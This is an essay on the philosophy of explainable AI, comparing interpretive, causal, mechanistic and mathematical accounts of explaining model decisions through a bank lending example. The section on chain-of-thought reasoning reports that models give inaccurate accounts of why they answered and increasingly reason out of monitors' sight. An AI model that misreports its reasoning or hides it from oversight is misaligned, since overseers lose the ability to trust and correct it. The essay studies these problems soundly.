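A language-model agent uses a text-generating model, often with other software, to carry out tasks. Suppose a bank uses one to prepare loan files. It finds that a payslip is missing, writes to the applicant, and contacts the employer when the applicant doesn't reply. The intentional stance is useful here because anyone who knows that the agent's goal is to complete the file can predict that it will try another way to get the payslip, though not which one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to view some AI systems as intentional agents. It also points out that intentional explanations assume an agent has several options and a way of choosing among them, so they readily answer contrastive questions, which ask why the agent did one thing rather than another.

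An agent like this can also discuss why debt matters to a lender, so the objection from interpretative theories is weaker here than it is for the wolf classifier. But its answer has to be accurate about the agent as well as sensible about lending. A language model may defend the opposite decision just as fluently if asked, so a better test would be whether the agent's decisions across many files fit its stated concerns.

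The objection from causal theories also applies to agents, since nobody has shown how a network's states could amount to taking something as a reason. But nobody has explained this in detail for neurons either, and people still have reasons. The objection identifies a gap in our knowledge of these systems, but it doesn't show that they have no reasons.

Graff's later dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, argues that no current or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because such systems do not share the human "form of life", an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* summarises this idea as the view that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. This is a plausible reason to doubt that the bank's agent cares about fairness. It is a weaker reason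 to doubt that the agent has a reason to contact the employer, because having that reason requires only a goal and a means of reaching it.

A similar point about responsibility counts against Zerilli's comparison between people and machines. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who give reasons for their decisions then regulate their behaviour to fit those reasons. A loan officer who tells one applicant that debt was the reason for the decision will therefore try to treat the next applicant's debt the same way. Running LIME on a lending model does not make the model more consistent.

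Agents fall somewhere between the officer and the lending model. A reason an agent writes down can influence what it does later in the same task, but it normally won't affect the next applicant's file unless someone saves it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a demanding standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who gives a reason takes on commitments and must repair or withdraw them if they conflict. Muhammad asks whether a short answer from the language model Claude Sonnet about banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends meets that standard or only resembles giving reasons. One answer is weak evidence either way, because commitments show in how the speaker responds when challenged.

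### Looking inside for beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants interpreters to use a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. He uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. Finding the active concepts in a network is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Interpreters also need to identify the attitude, because a system can represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group without having that as a goal.

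The long-term aim is a thought log, which would record a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it and identify the internal mechanisms responsible. Chalmers expects this to take decades.

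Lewis asked how to get from physical facts to attitudes, and Chalmers asks how to get there from computational facts. An answer needs a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Many theories appeal to what the state correlates with (information) or what it leads the system to do (use). Researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello have combined the two. They found activity that matched the positions of the pieces, then altered it to match a different board, and the network chose moves that suited that board.

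The same approach might help researchers choose between the two interpretations of the lending model. If a large lending network had one component that tracked the chance of default and another that tracked poverty, researchers could alter each and see which one changed the refusals. They still might not identify a goal, because the network might respond to poverty only as a sign of likely default. Chalmers also reports that the leading methods are better at finding something like beliefs than at finding goals, which limits their use here because the two interpretations differ mainly about the goal. There is nothing further to find in the two-flag rule, so the only aims to investigate are the bank's.

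To sidestep disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. The project can then cover systems that nobody would call conscious, but generalized attitudes don't satisfy Graff's interpretative condition, because a thermostat doesn't see anything good about the temperature it aims for. A thought log might therefore explain what a system does without settling whether it acts for reasons. Chalmers, a pluralist about explanation, thinks an account of the algorithm will often predict better, while an account of the attitudes can be easier to understand and can capture patterns that the algorithmic account misses.

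### What does written reasoning add?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a thought log that the model writes itself in ordinary sentences. Chalmers thinks it could serve as one in the best case, but warns that such text is often unfaithful to the internal process and probably leaves a lot out. He cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models often make false claims about why they gave an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that asking models to explain their decisions can produce misleading answers.

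Sarkar (2024) concludes that a language model's "explanations" of its output are not real explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the mechanical process behind it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this criticism confuses explaining an output with tracing the mechanism that produced it. It holds that people want "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense", and that people have no clear view of their own mechanisms either.

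Baum and colleagues distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. If the bank's agent writes that an applicant's repayments would take up half of their income, this may be a good normative reason to refuse the loan even if the agent actually refused because of the applicant's postcode. The stated reason is useful to someone who wants to know whether the refusal is defensible, but not to someone who suspects discrimination, who needs to know the motivating reason.

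"Because" can introduce an explanation of something or the speaker's own reason, which makes the two easy to confuse. Freitag distinguishes these uses in *Reasons and 'because'*. A speaker who gives a reason expresses a belief rather than describing it. If the agent's "because your debt is high" describes how it reached its output, people can test the description and may find it false. If it expresses a belief, the agent must have a belief to express, which brings back the dispute about whether models have reasons.

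The timing of the text also matters. Steps the model writes before an answer become part of its input, so they can help cause the answer. A researcher could test this by changing the sentence about debt, letting the model continue, and seeing whether it reaches a different decision. An explanation requested afterwards can't have caused the decision, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

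Models can also do much of their reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can complete a much wider range of tasks with no written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. So even if every sentence the bank's agent writes about debt is true and affects its decision, the bank can't rule out that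 the postcode also affects it.

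## How do defenders of causal and mechanistic explanation reply?

The bank could test the postcode's influence by changing it in an applicant's file and running the agent again. Defenders of causal explanation think XAI should mostly consist of work like this. They accept that people often can't follow the causal facts about a model, but they deny that simplifying those facts turns them into interpretations.

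### Explanation first, interpretation second

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that XAI researchers don't need a new idea of explanation, because philosophers of science have been developing accounts of it since the 1940s. Each account includes something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. The paper applies four of these accounts to an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, the network agreed with expert radiologists 90% of the time across four categories of density.

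| Account | What does the explaining | Ordinary example | The mammogram network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and facts that logically imply the result | A steel ball moves because magnets attract such metals and someone has brought a magnet close | The weights, the numbers in the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws and facts that make the result probable | A patient's mutated *BRCA1* gene raised her chance of breast cancer | The training procedure and data, which explain why the network is usually right |
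| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and the points where they interact | Two opposite sound waves meet and cancel out | Signals that pass between the nodes and layers |
| New mechanist | Organised parts and what they do | Ribosomes and RNA build a protein | Nodes and layers, and their activities from input to classification |

None of these accounts limits how complicated an explanation can be. A valid argument can have a million premises, and a mechanism can have a billion parts. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that making a network more complex never makes its outputs less explainable. It does make the explanations harder to understand, but that is a different problem because understanding also depends on the person. Students, for example, often have an explanation they don't understand.

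Interpretivists say that a causal record explains nothing to anyone until someone has selected from it and given the numbers a meaning. Erasmus and colleagues reverse this order. For them, the explanation comes first, and interpretation turns it into another explanation that is easier to understand. An explanation of the loan refusal might begin: "*x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, and the model outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ · *x*₂ = 1." This already implies the output. If the applicant can't follow it, someone can replace *x*₁ with "low income", *x*₂ with "high debt" and the output with "refusal".

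Erasmus and colleagues call this a total interpretation, because it changes every part of the explanation. A partial interpretation keeps some parts, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof of the same theorem from the same premises. An interpretation can also be local, covering only some cases. If a network outputs the absolute value of any number, someone who cares only about positive numbers can say that it returns its input unchanged. LIME's explanations are both local and approximate.

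The argument shows that a network can have an explanation that nobody can follow. It is less effective against Nyrup and Robinson, who use "explanation" for an act that helps an audience understand something, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. The scheme also leaves out one kind of interpretation. A person who asks whether the refusal was caution or exclusion doesn't want an easier version of the same deduction. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that this person is asking about the bank, not the network.

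### Is the claim trivial or false?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, since something always did, and false if an explanation is a true description that someone can give. Erasmus and colleagues use the word in the second sense, so Páez argues that each of their four accounts of explanation fails.

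The first account needs laws, and Carl Hempel, who developed it, required laws to be general. A network's weights are particular facts about one artefact, so a list of them isn't a law. The statistical account shows only that the network is reliable. Knowing that a good cat detector usually recognises cats doesn't explain how it recognised this one. As for the two causal accounts, Páez considers talk of causes inside a network "purely analogical", because its nodes pass each other numbers, not anything physical. The computer's chips do contain physical causes, but Páez sees no way to match these to the mathematical steps, partly because each run can use different physical elements.

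Páez also argues that nobody can check whether a description of the hidden layers is true, since many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. This is the weakest objection, because the bank has a file containing the weights and doesn't need to infer them from the model's predictions. An applicant who has no access to the file is in a worse position, but the reason is legal rather than philosophical.

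The objection about laws is better, but a defender of causal explanation can accept it and give up Hempel's account, which Páez says philosophers now regard as a museum piece. Páez suggests that James Woodward's account would have been a more natural choice. On his account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Erasmus and colleagues don't rely on it because they think it includes pragmatic standards, such as being "deeper or more satisfying", that shouldn't affect whether something is explainable.

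This decision has a drawback. In a well-known example, someone says that some salt dissolved because it was put in water and a magician had hexed it. Erasmus and colleagues say that an irrelevant addition like the hex makes an explanation worse but still leaves it an explanation. By the same standard, a complete list of a lending model's weights explains a refusal even if most of them made no difference to it. Woodward's account gives the bank a reason to leave those weights out, because changing them would not have changed the outcome.

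Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI", and would judge people's understanding of a model by what it lets them do, such as predict how a different input would change the output. Running the model can show that such a prediction is wrong, so adopting this test doesn't mean accepting interpretivism.

### Studying a network as biologists study an organism

A second group of defenders focuses more on how to explain networks than on whether they are explainable in principle. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) criticize most XAI research for following a "divide-and-conquer" strategy. They argue that researchers choose a method for each audience and situation, and that the results together don't explain how the system works as a whole.

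Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing hadn't predicted this. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but it wouldn't have shown why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

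They recommend treating a complex network like an organism whose organisation nobody designed. Researchers divide the network's behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the network that seems to carry it out (localisation), and then put the parts back together to check that they produce the behaviour (recomposition). These steps come from the "new mechanist" philosophers, who studied how biologists and neuroscientists make discoveries and sum up their view as "explaining why by explaining how".

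*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes an image classifier as a mechanism. Its entities include neurons, layers, and filters that slide across the image to detect patterns. Its activities include combining the filters' results and discarding weak signals. The mechanism starts when someone gives it an image and ends when it assigns a probability to each possible label. Most of its parts are themselves mechanisms with smaller parts, and Rabiza says practical considerations and people's interests determine where the analysis should stop.

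That is a significant concession to the interpretivists. Kästner and Crook make a similar one at the start, when they adopt the view that a system is opaque relative to a person's interests and knowledge. But they draw a different conclusion. If a safety inspector needs to know how a system will behave in untested situations, the inspector's interests are a reason to study the mechanism more thoroughly. The main drawback is the amount of work this takes. Their leading example covers only the first five layers of one image classifier.

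### An experiment on curve detectors

That example shows what a causal test can rule out. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they used a computer to generate an image that made it respond as strongly as possible. Some neurons' images contained curves, and the researchers traced those neurons' connections back towards the input. Neurons near the input detected simple edges, later ones combined the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combined those. The whole circuit had about 50,000 parameters.

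The generated images were weak evidence, because people easily see what they expect in a strange picture. The researchers therefore checked which ordinary photographs activated the neurons, and these photographs also contained curves. But curves in photographs belong to objects, so the neurons might have been detecting a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. Both hypotheses fitted the photographs, and both described a plausible function for a neuron in an image classifier.

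To separate them, the researchers made artificial images that kept a curve the same while changing its colour or filling in the shape. The neurons responded to the curve regardless of these changes, which ruled out the hypothesis about particular objects. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand, setting the weights according to what the team thought it had learned. The handmade circuit responded to the same images very much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

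The handmade circuit shows that the proposed design is enough to produce the behaviour, but it can't show that the trained neurons do nothing else. The artificial images show only what the neurons respond to. To find out what the rest of the network does with the neurons' signals, a researcher has to change the activity inside the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a standard for such tests from Jacqueline Harding. By this standard, a pattern of activity represents a property if the pattern correlates with the property, the network uses the pattern, and a researcher can make the pattern *mis*represent the property. Suppose a large lending network has a component that seems to represent high debt. A researcher could record its activity for an applicant with high debt, then copy that activity into a run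 for someone who has a low income but no debt. If the component represents high debt, the network should treat the second applicant as a debtor and refuse the loan. If the decision stays the same, the component may only be correlated with debt, or the network may also represent debt elsewhere.

### Are there explanations inside the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further than the other mechanists. They argue that a network that copes well with new cases contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They also say that an explanation has to meet four conditions to count as mechanistic interpretability.

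The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it. The bank's agent is a system that includes a language model, instructions and tools, so reading its written reasoning doesn't count. The explanation must also be ontic, meaning that it refers only to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing each step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps. This condition also excludes correlations, general laws and purposes, so "the heart is there to pump blood" would not qualify. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define this separately, but it usually means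 that some possible result would show the explanation to be wrong.

The third condition excludes most of the explanations interpretivists care about because those explanations cite purposes, as when someone explains a refusal as ordinary caution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are marking out a field, not ranking it above others, so their conditions can't show that interpretive explanations are defective.

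Their claim that networks contain explanations is a more serious challenge. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's own. If *sᵢ* is the activity that the explanation predicts at layer *i*, and *xᵢ* is the activity that actually occurs, then a faithful explanation has

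*sᵢ* ≈ *xᵢ* at every layer *i*

for the inputs in question. This is stricter than producing the same outputs. Suppose one lending program counts an applicant's flags and refuses the loan if there are two. Another checks for low income and looks at debt only if it finds it. The two programs make the same decision about everyone. But for an applicant with high debt and a good income, the first program reaches a count of one, whereas the second never looks at the debt. An account of the second program would be an unfaithful explanation of the first.

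Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their view with an argument that philosophers have long used to defend scientific theories. If theories weren't at least roughly true, their success in predicting new results would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success with new cases would likewise be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If it correctly predicts the activity at each layer, including after interventions, it probably matches the ur-explanation.

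The second step is more convincing than the first. The classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture could have done well on new photographs from the same source. Its success would have been good evidence that it had picked up something real, the snow, but not that it had learned anything true about wolves. Their view that each network has only one ur-explanation is also hard to reconcile with the many incompatible circuits Méloux and colleagues found in a tiny network. Requiring an explanation to match the activity at every layer would rule out some of those circuits, but people could still group the same activity into steps in different ways.

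Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts the researcher starts with and what the researcher wants to do with the result. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety requires more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly in one direction. They also admit that their whole approach depends on people being able to understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. If a network relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms, it would still have an ur-explanation, but no one could use it. They leave arguments for the conjecture to future work.

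### "Causality in disguise"

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, applies a similar idea to all of XAI. Karimi thinks the correct explanation is the true causal model of whatever the question is about, so XAI is "causality in disguise". On this view, the correct explanation exists but is hard to obtain, though researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of one to compare their methods with.

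A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes, and probabilities for factors outside the model. In the lending example, the equation for the refusal is *x*₁ · *x*₂. A larger model might include illness, which can lower a person's income and increase their debt. Karimi divides XAI into questions about the data, the model and individual decisions. For example, "Why are most successful applicants men?" is about the world that produced the data, and "How can I get my loan approved?" is about a decision.

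Karimi proves that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all these questions accurately and completely, and that anyone whose model differs from it will get at least one wrong. The proofs are short because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the questions. Karimi defends the result as an ideal to aim for, like the best possible classifier, which nobody has but which researchers can try to approximate. However, interpretivists deny that a correct causal answer is always a complete one, and a theorem can't refute them if it defines "complete" in a way that assumes they are wrong.

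Karimi includes the world outside the model, which gives causal theorists a better argument. The bank chose its two flags for some reason. Suppose the minutes show that the managers wanted to reduce losses after a series of defaults, and that they rejected a third flag because it would have shut out too many reliable borrowers. This would be evidence that caution caused the rule. Much of what looks like a question of meaning would then be a question about causes, as Weber thought. Causes would not settle every question, because a rule adopted out of caution might still shut out most of the town's poor residents, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is exclusion.

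Karimi also grants that no single choice of variables is correct everywhere, and that the variables should suit the people who need the explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue the same from within the mechanist tradition. Sparse autoencoders, which are programs that break a network's activity into simpler features, can split one broad feature into several narrower ones, depending on the settings. Researchers often worry about this because they expect one true way to divide the network. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists don't expect this of a body. The firing of a nerve cell is a single event to someone studying the brain, but a complicated mechanism to someone studying the channels in the cell's membrane, and neither description is more real.

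They therefore judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand its causes, predict its behaviour and intervene in it. This conflicts with the idea of a unique ur-explanation, but it doesn't help interpretivists much. Researchers may choose whether to study neurons or larger groups based on their goals, but they still need experiments to find out which neurons or groups make a difference to the network's behaviour.

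### Does naming a neuron take interpretation?

Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons represented visual attributes, such as red or a vertical edge. According to Williams and colleagues, many researchers came to doubt this as models grew and to suspect that a feature is often spread across several neurons.

Whether researchers study single neurons or groups of them, someone has to decide what counts as one concept. A neuron in a lending network might respond to payday loans, pawnshops and overdrafts. These could be counted as three concepts or as one, expensive short-term credit. Williams and colleagues distinguish between a representation's vehicle, which is the part of the network that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. Researchers can identify the vehicle precisely and still be unsure of its content.

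Experiments can reduce the uncertainty. The researchers could give the network an expensive ten-year loan and a free overdraft. If the neuron responds only to the loan, it is tracking cost rather than duration, and "short-term credit" is the wrong name. A name is therefore a hypothesis that can turn out to be false, as the one about curved objects did. Although the researchers have to supply the concept, the neuron's responses determine whether it fits.

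Some names imply more than any experiment could show. One researcher might call the neuron an "expensive credit" detector and another an "exploitative credit" detector. If both words apply to exactly the same loans, the two researchers will make the same predictions about every test. They disagree about whether lenders who charge that much are exploiting people, which studying the network can't settle. This problem hardly arises for a curve detector, but it is much more likely for models that make decisions about people, where many of the available words already contain a judgement.

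### What if a model is a piece of mathematics?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, rejects causal explanations of models but is not an interpretivist. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function, and software in general is abstract. The same lending model can run on the bank's server or on a laptop, and if the laptop overheats and gives a wrong answer, the fault is in the laptop and not the model. Physical causes exist in the machines that run the model but, strictly speaking, not in the model itself, so Buijsman thinks Erasmus and colleagues are wrong to describe the model's signals as causal interactions.

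Dependence replaces causation. If the applicant's debt flag had been 0, the output would have been 0, and this is true of the function whether or not a computer runs it. Buijsman finds that the conditions in Woodward's definition of an intervention still make sense with "depends on" in place of "causes". Researchers can therefore keep their experiments, and most XAI methods already test how the output would differ if the input did.

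Mathematical dependence poses a difficulty because it seems to work in both directions. If a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among three children, each child gets seven and two are left over. Someone who knows the shares and the remainder can work back to 23. Likewise, anyone who knows that the two-flag rule refused an applicant can infer that the applicant had high debt, but the refusal doesn't explain the debt. Buijsman's solution is that a program, unlike most mathematical objects, has an order. Whenever it runs, the earlier steps supply values to the later ones, never the reverse.

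This solution brings causation back in, because the order of the steps matters only when a machine carries them out, and Buijsman accepts that the asymmetry comes from carrying them out. The applicant is also asking about a particular event, the refusal that the bank's computer produced that day, and that event had causes. So in practice the bank can still say that the debt flag caused the refusal, as long as it means that run of the program and not the function the program computes.

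The mathematical view is more useful for explanations that don't involve any particular run. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem about fairness. Suppose a bank's model flags people who are likely to default, and the bank wants it to treat two groups equally in three ways. It should flag the same share of each group, catch the same share of each group's defaulters, and clear the same share of each group's reliable borrowers. Let *b* be the share of a group who would default, *t* the share of defaulters the model flags, and *n* the share of reliable borrowers it clears. The share of the whole group that it flags is

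*t* · *b* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *b*)

If *t* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.9 for both groups, the model flags 17% of a group in which 10% would default and 31% of a group in which 30% would default. The shares are equal only if the groups default at the same rate, or if the model flags reliable borrowers as often as defaulters, which would make it useless.

The theorem explains why the bank's engineers keep failing to meet all three standards, however they retrain the model. This explanation involves no mechanism and is the same for the engineers, the regulator and the applicant. The theorem doesn't determine which standard the bank should give up.

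## What makes one interpretation of a model better than another?

The engineers and the regulator can disagree about which standard of fairness the bank should give up, but the theorem shows that the bank can't keep all three. Interpretivists need to show that some explanations can be ruled out too. A critic might say that if people's questions and concepts help determine what an explanation contains, the bank's account of its model is no better or worse than anyone else's.

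Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, responds to this worry by separating moderate from radical context dependence. Context determines what a person is asking in the moderate kind, and in the radical kind it also determines which answers are acceptable, so an explanation's quality could depend on the listener's mood. Suppose the refused applicant wants to know which similar applications the model would have approved. People may disagree about what "similar" means, but any answer has to describe where the model switches from refusal to approval, and someone can check that description by running the model.

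So some answers are simply wrong. The harder cases are explanations that are partly wrong on purpose, as most surrogates are.

### Are post hoc explanations only rationalizations?

A loan officer who dislikes an applicant may refuse the loan and then look for a respectable reason. Some critics think that post hoc methods do something similar for models. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent advantage of such methods "fool's gold" and the understanding they produce "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

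1. An XAI explanation consists of a model that computes a different function from the black box.
2. This model imitates the black box imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So XAI explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a readable surrogate imitated the black box perfectly, the bank could use the surrogate and throw the black box away. But Fleisher rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have both features. The ideal gas law is an example:

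*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* as a constant. The theory behind it assumes that gas molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for this. Yet a student who learns the ideal gas law still understands something about why gases behave as they do.

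Biologists sometimes make assumptions that are even further from the truth. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has found food will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how this could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model falsely assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and genetic mixing, which makes the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

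Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this sort idealizations. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits. They make the model simple enough to follow and mark some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero. They also leave out influences that are real but irrelevant to the person asking, such as the effect of a change in income far larger than the applicant could manage. Fleisher thinks a good surrogate must also predict well, since anyone can invent a simple model that is false.

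The two-flag rule shows how this can work. If all four possible cases count equally, the best linear imitation of the rule is

score = 0.5 *x*₁ + 0.5 *x*₂ − 0.25

where *x*₁ stands for low income and *x*₂ for high debt, as before.

| Applicant | Output of the rule | Score from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | 0 | −0.25 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.25 |
| High debt only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both flags | 1 | 0.75 |

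The surrogate adds where the rule multiplies, and all four of its scores are wrong. But if people treat every score above 0.5 as a refusal, the surrogate gets all four decisions right. Anyone who knew its formula and the cut-off could predict what the bank would do, which supports Fleisher's case against the third premise.

In practice, an applicant would probably see only the two weights. "Income 0.5, debt 0.5" suggests that paying off the debt would get them only halfway to a loan, when in fact it would be enough. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and roughly when this matters, but the applicant can't tell which features of the surrogate to ignore.

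### When a model is not yet an explanation

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) also compares surrogates to scientific models, but treats the comparison as a reason for caution. It quotes the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but not for satellite navigation, which has to account for general relativity. An engineer knows when to switch theories, but a layperson who is given a surrogate as "the explanation" of a decision usually doesn't know that it has limits.

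Mittelstadt and colleagues describe what such a person is missing using a scheme from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A model has positive analogies (properties that match the thing it represents), negative analogies (properties that don't) and neutral analogies (properties that nobody has checked). In the loan surrogate, the four decisions are a positive analogy and the addition is a negative one. For a surrogate of a network with hundreds of inputs, much of the comparison would be neutral. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain.

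They illustrate the weakness of linear surrogates with insects. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If it had three wings, the person would probably still think it was a bee that had lost a wing. If it had two, they might decide it was a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single number can capture how much the wings matter, because this depends on how many are missing and on the number of legs.

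Mittelstadt and colleagues describe surrogates as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert can use one to work out what would happen if the data were different, but they see no reason to make the applicant do this work. They prefer methods that search directly for a counterfactual. One such method looks for an altered application *c* by solving

min over *c*, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

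where *x* is the real application, *f*(*c*) is the model's output for the altered one, *T* is the output the applicant wants and *d* measures how far apart the two applications are. A large *λ* makes it costly to miss the target, while *d* keeps the changes small. For the refused applicant, the search could return an application with only low income or one with only high debt. Both answers are exactly right, because they come from the model itself and not from an imitation.

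This avoids the problem of approximation, but the developer who defines *d* still has to decide whether clearing a debt is a smaller change than earning more. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a single alternative may not be relevant to what the person wants to know. Räz adds that a contrast can leave out what needs explaining. If the bank tells the applicant how they would have to change to satisfy its model, it takes the model for granted. The applicant might do better to ask why the bank uses that model when another would have approved them.

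Fleisher thinks Mittelstadt and colleagues underestimate how much people can learn from idealized models, though Fleisher also considers counterfactual methods promising. They disagree less than it seems. Fleisher shows that a surrogate can provide understanding while misrepresenting the model, but admits that well-supported surrogates may currently be rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues show that people often won't gain that understanding unless someone explains the surrogate's limits. A bank that wants to rely on Fleisher's defence therefore has to tell the applicant about the cut-off as well as the weights.

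### Two threats to objectivity

Räz gives a more general account of why this is difficult. A good explanation has to be both understandable to people and factive, or true, and these requirements conflict. A full record of how the model reached its output would be true, but nobody could understand it, so the bank has to leave things out or distort them, and each distortion makes the answer less true.

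Each requirement also threatens objectivity in its own way. If an explanation is good whenever a particular listener feels they have grasped it, then explanations are subjective. Scientists largely avoid this problem because they rely on a consensus among experts about whether people can grasp an explanation. That consensus may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on any one person's judgment. Loan applicants don't belong to a community that could reach such a consensus. Räz considers giving laypeople a sketch of the experts' explanation. The sketch may mislead them if nobody tells them how it differs from the full explanation, but telling them may bring back the overload it was meant to prevent. One solution is for an expert to guide each person through the differences that matter for their purposes, but this would cost much more than sending everyone the same letter.

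The threat to truth comes from idealization. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends avoiding it altogether by using models that people can read, such as lists of rules. Räz agrees where such models predict equally well. Recent results suggest they often do on tabular data, which would include most loan applications. But where a readable model predicts less well, truth of another kind is lost, because people get a perfect explanation of a model that describes the world less accurately.

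Räz requires at minimum that people who use an idealization label it as one. This may not be enough, since later users tend to drop the labels. For example, an analyst might write that income and debt each contribute half "in a linear approximation that counts all cases equally", but the applicant could easily be told that "half of the reason was your income".

### Putting an explanation to the test

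An explanation can also earn trust by surviving a test it might have failed. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that XAI can help scientists understand the world as well as their models, but only if the resulting explanations make testable predictions. They compare this with the history of scurvy. The British navy began issuing lemons to all its sailors in 1797, yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Those who believed citrus juice cured scurvy could not explain these failures. Identifying vitamin C explained them and led to a cheap synthetic remedy.

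Their best case comes from drug research. Some compounds act on one target in the body, such as an enzyme, while others act on two. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, to tell the two kinds apart. They then used Shapley values to find which parts of a molecule had led to the prediction "dual-target". In several compounds these parts formed a recognisable structure, and in two of them it was caffeine. The models also misclassified almost all of the few compounds that contained caffeine but acted on only one target, which is good evidence that the models relied on caffeine.

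A model can rely on a feature that is only correlated with the outcome, so its reliance on caffeine does not show that caffeine actually helps a compound act on two targets. Feldmann and colleagues therefore searched the literature and found an earlier study of a different set of caffeine-based molecules, which acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left.

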